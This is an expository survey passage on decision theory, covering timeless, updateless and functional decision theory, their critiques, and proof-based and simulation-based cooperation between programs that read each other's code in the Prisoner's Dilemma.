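Under timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. It maximises:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(this computation outputs a □→ o | e) × U(o)

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow", and e stands for whatever else the agent knows. Yudkowsky claimed that TDT gives good answers to 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. In his 2010 paper, he argued that CDT and EDT agents that could edit themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

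But the formula still contains e, so the agent updates on its observations before it compares its options. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem shows why this matters. A reliable and honest predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the predictor explains the setup and asks for the $100.

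Once a TDT agent knows the coin has landed heads, it considers only scenarios in which that happened. Paying loses $100 in all of them, so the agent refuses. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A TDT agent that saw the game coming would therefore rewrite itself to pay, even though TDT was supposed to make such rewriting unnecessary. Yudkowsky agreed that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but had no general theory that produced it. He thought Nesov and Dai might have found one.

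### Updateless and functional decision theory

Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In it, an AI's decision algorithm S receives an input X and must return an output Y. S has a list of programs that might describe the world, some of which contain S. For each possible Y, S estimates how all these programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. S never removes a program from the list because of what it has observed. It can ignore programs that its output would not affect, which often has the same result as updating.

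Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the agent's decision procedure S returns "pay" on heads, the agent ends with nothing on heads and, when the predictor is accurate, $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the agent keeps its $100 either way. The predictor need not be very good. If deciding to pay raises the probability that the predictor forecasts payment by d, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 × d − 0.5 × $100 more than refusing, so the agent pays whenever d is above 1%.

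The 2009 version of UDT chose an output for one input at a time, which can fail when several copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating, and each wins $10 if they choose differently. Each copy's best choice depends on the other's, so choosing one output at a time gives neither copy a reason to prefer A or B. If each copy instead looks for the best policy for both numbers, it will find that "A for 1 and B for 2" and the reverse are equally good. Both copies break the tie in the same way, so they win. In February 2010, Dai revised UDT so that the agent chooses a whole policy.

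Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for philosophers. It uses the same do( ) operation as the formula for CDT:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a diagram of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and E[U | …] is its expected utility. FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides, but on the right it is only the name of a node in the diagram. The agent doesn't need to know the node's value beforehand, because it tries each value in turn.

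Unlike a CDT agent, an agent using this formula intervenes on the output of its decision function rather than on its physical act, and it leaves P unchanged when it observes x. The observation determines only which node the agent sets. An agent that sees a full transparent box sets the node for "what my function outputs on seeing a full box", and works out that the box would probably have been empty if that output had been "take both". By the same reasoning, it would pay in counterfactual mugging.

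Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses policies, but they use acts in the formula to keep it simple. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The theories compare as follows.

| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Probabilities it uses |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its physical act | Updated on its observations |
| TDT | The output of its computation | Updated on its observations |
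| UDT (2009) | The output of its computation for one input | From before its observations |
| UDT (revised 2010) | The policy its computation outputs | From before its observations |
| FDT | The output of its decision function, or its policy in the preferred version | From before its observations |

### A partner who usually makes the same choice

These theories give an agent a reason to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even when its partner is not an exact copy. With the payoffs used earlier, an EDT agent cooperates when the probability q that its partner's choice matches its own is above 3/4. An FDT agent also cooperates above this threshold if the choices match because the partner's choice depends on the agent's decision.

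The two can differ because an EDT agent counts every correlation that remains after it accounts for what it knows, whereas an FDT agent counts only matches that depend on its decision. Suppose the partner's choice follows the agent's with probability r, and the partner otherwise chooses independently. Cooperating gains the agent one unit if the partner's choice follows its own, because it gets 2 instead of 1, and loses it one unit if not. So the agent should cooperate only if r is above one half. If the partner tosses a fair coin whenever it chooses independently, this is the same condition as q above 3/4.

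But two players might also match 90% of the time because a similar upbringing inclines them towards the same choice. If none of that correlation counts as dependence, r is zero and an FDT agent defects, even though an EDT agent that can't detect its own inclination might cooperate. The calculation is simple once r is known, but nobody has a general method for finding r.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that the others use CDT, each votes only if it already expects the rest to. FDT agents in the same position vote, because each recognises that the others are working through the same decision.

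### Dai's game against two timeless agents

In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a TDT agent would rewrite itself to defect. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. A powerful being has built two programs that use TDT and cannot modify themselves. One program's only goal is paperclips, and the other's is staples. A player submits a third program, whose code the other two can read. The being then picks two of the three programs at random to play one round, without revealing to either which opponent it has.

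If the player submits a CDT program, each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other TDT program, which will choose as it does, or the CDT program, which will defect. Cooperating yields 2.5 on average and defecting yields 1, so both TDT programs cooperate. The CDT program always faces one of them, so it gets 6. If the player submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5, so the player does better with CDT. A TDT agent that had to play in person and could edit itself first would turn itself into a defector, because the other two programs can't modify themselves and its edit therefore doesn't imply that they will make the same one.

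Yudkowsky answered that the game lies outside the class of problems TDT was meant for. Unlike the other party in Newcomb's Problem, which responds to what the agent chooses, the other programs in Dai's game respond to how the submitted program's choice depends on theirs. He had already listed such cases as unsolved, because they can lead to an endless regress. It makes sense to cooperate with a partner that will cooperate if and only if it expects cooperation. But the partner applies the same test, so each has to predict how the other's choice depends on a prediction of its own choice, which in turn depends on another prediction, and so on. Two similar agents in a symmetric game can stop the regress by assuming they will reach the same conclusion, but Yudkowsky knew of no general way to stop it when the agents have different options or reason differently.

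He also suggested that the TDT programs might defect whenever someone submits a CDT program. The CDT program would then get 1 instead of 6, so nobody would have a reason to submit it. But if someone submitted it anyway, each TDT program would lose 1.5 on average by defecting. Whether such a policy deters anyone may depend on which side settles its policy first, a problem that comes up again in bargaining.

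### Impossible suppositions

A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's decision function outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The agent can't deduce what would follow from that supposition, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They would have liked an operator that takes any logical statement and describes what the world would be like if it were true, but it isn't clear how to define one. FDT's formula avoids the problem by taking the diagram G as given.

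To get around this, they consider having the agent imagine that it uses a different decision function, rather than that its own function gives a different output. But the Predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. The agent would still have to suppose that everything that models this function behaves as if the function had given different outputs, which is the same impossible supposition.

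Their main reply is that people manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as what a predictor would have forecast if the agent's output had been different. The example from mathematics shows that rough methods exist, but mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has already worked out what it will do must reason from a statement it knows is false.

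Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic agent can take only one action, they say, so a CDT agent that compares several is considering things that can't happen. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison on the grounds that a CDT agent doesn't hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed when it imagines acting differently, so it never has to imagine a past that guarantees one act followed by a different act. This seems right, because there is a possible world in which the agent's body moves differently, but none in which the same function gives a different output for the same input.

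CDT is not fully specified either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a real machine consists of transistors that can break or overheat, and that nobody has explained how to draw a causal diagram of one in which its "action" is a single node. A diagram for UDT must also identify which algorithms the physical parts are running. It must account for cases such as a partner who does what the agent does 80% of the time, and programs that resemble the agent's without referring to it.

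### Which processes run the same computation

William MacAskill writes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many people in the online rationality community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. One of his objections is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators compute different things. If it means "positive" in that country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the answer depends on how people interpret the displays. An FDT agent's choice can depend on whether its partner runs the same algorithm, so its choice would then depend on someone's interpretation too.

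Dependence can come in degrees, which answers part of this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model is imperfect, its forecast still depends on the agent's decision, but less strongly. This covers noisy copies but leaves the question of interpretation open, and they take no position on what computations ultimately are. An agent could ignore the notation and ask only whether its partner's behaviour would vary with its own decision, but answering that requires the missing account of logical counterfactuals. The case for the theory is strongest when one program runs twice on the same input, because everyone agrees that the outputs must match.

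### Cases in which functional decision theory seems to lose

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already been revised once and the editors rejected it. Schwarz favours taking both boxes, and he argues that FDT agents can do worse than CDT agents. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and used FDT, and he would rather live miserably than never have existed. An FDT agent reasons that if its decision procedure led to not having children, its father would probably have had none, so it has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in the same position has none and is happier.

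A defender of FDT can reply that the comparison is uneven, because the CDT agent benefits from a father who used FDT. If its father had used CDT, it would probably not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in which someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. They say the fair comparison is with a CDT agent punished for acting like a copy of itself, but they admit they have no general method for matching problems in this way. Their claim that FDT is reflectively stable, "so far as we know", covers only fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem. They have no formal definition of fairness, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

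If Schwarz were building an agent to do well for itself, he would keep CDT and make the agent care about others and about its own integrity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose that the agent adds k times the other player's payoff to its own. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 2k and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1 + k. The agent cooperates in both cases when k is above one half, so it would cooperate even with a player certain to defect, unless its values took account of how the other player behaves. Schwarz's approach also changes the agent's goals, which the replacement theories are supposed to preserve.

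MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb inside it that will kill the agent painfully, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it forecast that the agent would take the right box, and it left a note saying so. If it had forecast the left box, there would be no bomb. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never deal with a predictor again.

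An FDT agent takes the left box and dies. A policy of taking the left box saves the $100 that the right box costs and almost never kills the agent, because the predictor nearly always foresees the choice and leaves the bomb out. That policy therefore has the higher expected utility unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill finds that choice unacceptable, since the agent can see the bomb and could save its life for $100.

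Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder version of this conclusion. They hold that an agent should refuse a blackmailer even when it knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, provided that such errors are rare enough. A defender would say that agents who take the left box almost never face Bomb, and that a rule should be judged by how it does across all the cases it might face. MacAskill can accept that it may be better to be the kind of agent that takes the left box and still deny that taking it is rational once the bomb is there. This is the same dispute as the one over rational dispositions and irrational acts. For a designer who builds the agent before the predictor examines it, taking the left box is the better policy. The agent would not want to switch to CDT on seeing the bomb, because it would judge the switch by the same policy calculation. FDT therefore passes its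 own test of stability here, but someone who thinks the act is irrational will conclude that the agent is persisting in a mistake.

### The prior of an updateless agent

An updateless agent compares policies by its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything, so a mistake in the prior can affect its choices permanently. Let w be the prior probability of tails in counterfactual mugging. With an accurate predictor, the agent pays if $10,000 × w is more than $100 × (1 − w), which means w is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent with w = 2% would pay the $100 even after learning that the coin had been almost certain to land heads. An ordinary agent would correct this mistake as it learned more, but an updateless agent does so only if its policy already allows for the correction.

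Mathematical facts make the problem harder. Suppose that the predictor, instead of tossing a coin, checks whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent whose prior treats the digit as unknown will pay, but an agent that works out the digit before forming its prior will refuse if it knows the rewarding case was impossible. An updateless agent therefore needs to know how much mathematics to set aside when it compares policies. If it sets aside too little, it gives up gains it would once have wanted to secure, and if it sets aside too much, it can't work out what its policies would lead to.

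Dai's 2009 design treats the prior partly as a matter of preference. The designers give the agent a list of possible worlds, written as programs, and specify how much it cares about what happens in each one. The prior therefore affects what the agent is willing to sacrifice and for which worlds. Dai suggested that the list should by default cover every mathematical structure, because nobody can rule out that they all physically exist. He left open how an agent should handle logical uncertainty and how to translate human preferences into preferences over programs or mathematical structures.

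A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an agent decide from the position its designer was in when writing its code. The agent imagines that the designer had enough time to write down the best response to every possible input, and it gives the response the designer would have chosen for the input it received. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging, since its designer would have wanted it to. But if the designer would defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against another designer's program, the agent will defect too, so this approach does not guarantee cooperation.

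In *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure his theory was even on the right track, and that work on it had uncovered more problems than it had solved. One problem is that UDT assumes an agent does not care about itself in particular. A selfish agent that expects to be copied wants both copies to do well, but after the copying, each copy wants to benefit itself. Dai still considered the definition of logical counterfactuals and his game with two TDT agents unsolved. He also asked how people should reason about correlations between their own decisions and others', since UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people cannot do.

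## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Two programs that can read each other's code can sometimes do without the logical counterfactuals that functional decision theory needs. Each can try to prove what the other will do, or run the other's code to find out, and then act on the answer. Researchers have designed several such programs that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and most of them never cooperate with a defector. In each case the designer writes the condition for cooperating into the program, so these designs don't show whether an agent that only pursues its own goals would arrive at the same condition.

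### Program games and CliqueBot

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and its output is the player's move in the underlying game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

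In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe a program they call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character and otherwise defects. A program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text (a trick called quining), so CliqueBot can make the comparison without containing a complete copy of itself.

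With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 each. Anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot faces a defector and gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Even a designer who uses CDT has reason to submit CliqueBot, because the submitted code causally affects what the other program does. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching programs when the other program defects regardless of what it reads.

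Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use as a benchmark in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible without determining how the players divide the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, where the minimax payoff is 1, there is an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them 1.2 and 2.4.

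CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a tiny irrelevant change, such as a comment in the code, is enough to break cooperation. The comment has no effect when the program runs, but it makes the two texts different, so both programs defect. C++ and Python versions defect against each other for the same reason. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but the list would have to be drawn up in advance and would leave out any suitable program the designer hadn't thought of.

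If both players submit a program that runs the other and copies its move, neither program ever makes a move, although this approach seems more natural than examining the other program's text. Program A runs B on A's code. B then runs a new copy of A, which runs a new copy of B, and so on. No copy can answer until the copy it started has answered.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress by having the program look for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove.

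FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. Assuming that what PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates when its opponent defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no such proof exists. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because there is a short proof.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Most people expect both proof searches to fail because each program's cooperation depends on the other's. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and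 around 95% predicted defection.

Write □p for "PA can prove p". Löb showed that if PA can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then PA can prove p. One might expect PA to prove that conditional for every p, since we trust its proofs. But by Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements it can prove anyway. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If PA could prove that a proof of the hypothesis would make it true, PA could prove the hypothesis itself. (The same limit makes it difficult for an agent to trust the proofs of a successor.)

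The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If PA can prove S, then p." Assume that PA can prove □p → p. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then PA can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of p.
2. So p is provable, and by the assumption p is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S is provable, then p is true. That is exactly what S states, so PA has now proved S.
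4. Since PA has proved S, it can prove that S is provable, and p follows.

Suppose two FairBots are written differently. Let p be "the first cooperates with the second" and q be "the second cooperates with the first". The first cooperates exactly when it can prove that the second will, so p is equivalent to □q. Likewise, q is equivalent to □p.

1. Suppose that PA can prove "p and q".
2. Then PA can prove p, and it can prove q.
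3. Because p is provable, q is true. Because q is provable, p is true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning from the two programs' code, so it proves "if 'p and q' is provable, then p and q are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "p and q".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. This avoids the regress because the proof covers both moves at once, so neither program has to work through the other's reasoning first. The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot doesn't search for proofs of defection and defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails.

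The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues add that the programs can even use different systems of axioms, provided that both systems can prove everything in some shared system strong enough for the argument. For example, the programs still cooperate if one assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it isn't.

Critch considers how causal decision theory applies to two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither program's output affects the other's, so the theory seems to recommend printing "defect" at the last moment for a payoff of 3. But a program that did this would have different code, and FairBot would have read that code, found no proof of cooperation, and defected, so no program can get 3 against FairBot by defecting.

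### PrudentBot and programs that always cooperate

Against CooperateBot, FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. This falls short of the aim set out earlier, an agent that cooperates only when doing so serves its goals. Barasz and colleagues defend that aim with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it is very unlikely to mutate this way. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

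An alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the second condition, and the argument from Löb's theorem then works as before, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots also cooperate, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

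PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because doing so would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

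The table gives the payoff to each program on the left against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | Reworded copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues proved that programs of this type can't recognise CooperateBot without some test of how the opponent treats a third party. PA can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, and it can prove the same of FairBot when FairBot's partner is willing to cooperate. A program that considers only what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it can't tell the two apart, so it has to cooperate with both or with neither.

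Critch and colleagues suggest that in a population of programs, PrudentBots might drive out CooperateBots by defecting against them. This would leave DefectBots with fewer programs to exploit, making it harder for them to survive.

### No program is best against every opponent

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, after the modal logic that describes what a system can prove. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that they behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot doesn't have this property, so it isn't a modal agent. The researchers also showed how to calculate the outcome of any match between two modal agents, and two of them wrote a program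 that checked the results.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" does not prove that PrudentBot is the best program to submit. No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X someone could write another that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the opponents to modal agents does not solve this problem. TrollBot, for example, is a modal agent that cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

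A comparison limited to modal opponents can also miss weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. It does exactly as well as FairBot against modal agents, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code, and so defects against JustBot, could exploit it. Some versions of FairBot require proofs in ever stronger systems before they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with sufficiently demanding versions.

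"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" argues that PrudentBot may be good enough because nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot in practice, but it has no formal way to express this. The paper doesn't claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Its setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations, so it presents the theorems as evidence that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

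### Programs with limited computation

Nobody can run FairBot as described so far, because it considers proofs of every length and no program can decide in general whether a proof exists. Critch studied a version, FairBot(k), that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is too small for any relevant proof, two copies defect against each other. It wasn't obvious that a larger k would help, because the regress people imagine would exceed any finite limit.

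Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that

□₍f(k)₎ p(k) → p(k)

where f(k) is a limit on proof length that grows with k. Then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. For a proof system that is efficient at checking proofs, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

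To apply this to FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" and let f(k) equal k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The condition therefore holds, and two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k at once. Adapting that proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and the number of digits grows only logarithmically, so the adapted proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

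Programs with different code and different limits can also cooperate. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G characters that its opponent cooperates, where k is the program's limit and G is an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. He proved that any two G-fair programs cooperate if both their limits are large enough and the allowance grows fast enough. Critch and colleagues later extended the approach to uncertain behaviour. Their program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies with q = 0.95 both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

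The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding the size as an open problem. He writes that this would require verifying one of Critch's conditions inside a specific proof system and then using a repaired version of the argument for cooperation. He also suggests an experiment that tabulates the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

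The search itself is also slow, because a program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Real programs could use more efficient search methods, although programs with different designs might then need some shared standards.

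PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Barasz and colleagues expected all their programs to have limited versions with the same properties, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a limited PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that to prove FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot(k)'s search fails, which may take a longer proof than any FairBot(k) considered.

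Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the point with a program that looks for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find such a proof, because finding one would make its conclusion false. So the program defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer shows that it does. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger proof system for its second test. A program with a limit can only raise the limit, and Duclaux and colleagues have no general bound on how far it must do so. They trace the difficulty to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that no short proof leads to a contradiction.

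### Programs that cooperate unless they prove defection

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). CUPOD(k) searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. The limit matters even against DefectBot. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets nothing, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

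Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. This is surprising because CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so it looks friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with p(k) now standing for "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a short enough proof, the program finds it and defects, so p(k) is true. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough.

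So two FairBots defect when k is very small and cooperate when it is large, while two CUPODs do the reverse. A program's default move decides the outcome only if the search fails, so once the programs can reason well enough about each other, the outcome depends on which kind of proof they look for.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to become transparent to each other should first adopt policies more like FairBot's. Two companies may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they become transparent while each would still defect whenever it confidently predicts that the other will, that prediction could be self-fulfilling. This is an analogy, since the theorems are about programs that reason by formal proof. Critch and colleagues argue that the results could extend to any reasoner able to represent its own chains of reasoning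 and the resources they use, but they don't prove this.

It was originally an open question what happens when FairBot(k) meets CUPOD(k). The conjecture was that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. A symmetry argument suggested that the two programs make opposite moves, but it had a gap, because the proof checker might not treat the two moves symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap for a specific proof system. In their system, the labels for cooperation and defection stand for the numbers 0 and 1, and no axiom fixes which is which. Swapping the labels throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in FairBot's code gives CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k it defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

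Even experts can misjudge these games. Critch and colleagues described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In an exercise they marked as easy, they said that DIMCID and CooperateBot, which always cooperates, would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is false, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true. DIMCID can therefore prove its condition, so it defects. Since a short proof of defection would lead DIMCID to defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does defect when k is large enough. The proof system accepts the conditional only because DIMCID won't cooperate, which illustrates the trouble with impossible suppositions.

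### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld found a way for programs to simulate each other without running forever. He published it in 2019 and restates it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, giving it the ε-grounded FairBot's own code as input, and copies the result.

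When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first again, and so on. At each level, the program has probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. When that happens, each level above copies the move of the level below it, so the program at the top cooperates.

The probability of exactly n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ × ε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε at 5%, the average is 19, and there are more than 100 simulations about 0.6% of the time. With ε at 1%, the average rises to 99.

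A smaller ε makes the program slower but reduces its losses to defectors. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε, so it gets 1 − ε on average instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, while DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε. With ε at 5%, the program gets 0.95 and DefectBot gets 1.10. The program can therefore be exploited somewhat, but a player who submits DefectBot still gets less than the 2 available from cooperating, as long as ε is below one half. With Oesterheld's payoffs, which reward mutual cooperation more, this limit rises to two thirds.

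Oesterheld then asked whether programs built on these different principles cooperate with each other. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the others. The ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot, and the proof again uses Löb's theorem. Let p be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot". If p is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if p is provable, p is true, and by Löb's theorem p is provable.

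PrudentBot needs a small change to work with the ε-grounded program, which occasionally cooperates with DefectBot and so can't be proved to always defect against it. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε is 5%. If θ is higher than that, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded program cooperates only 5% of the time.

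Oesterheld also included CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate and form a program equilibrium, given suitable values of ε and θ. Designers who follow different approaches may therefore not need to agree on a single program. The result doesn't cover every combination of settings, and he mostly treats the proof-based programs as having unlimited time to search for proofs.

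Simulation is more practical than proof when the opponent is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas the ε-grounded program only has to run it. But Critch and colleagues think proof could be more efficient if programs first search for statements that cut short their reasoning about each other's reasoning.

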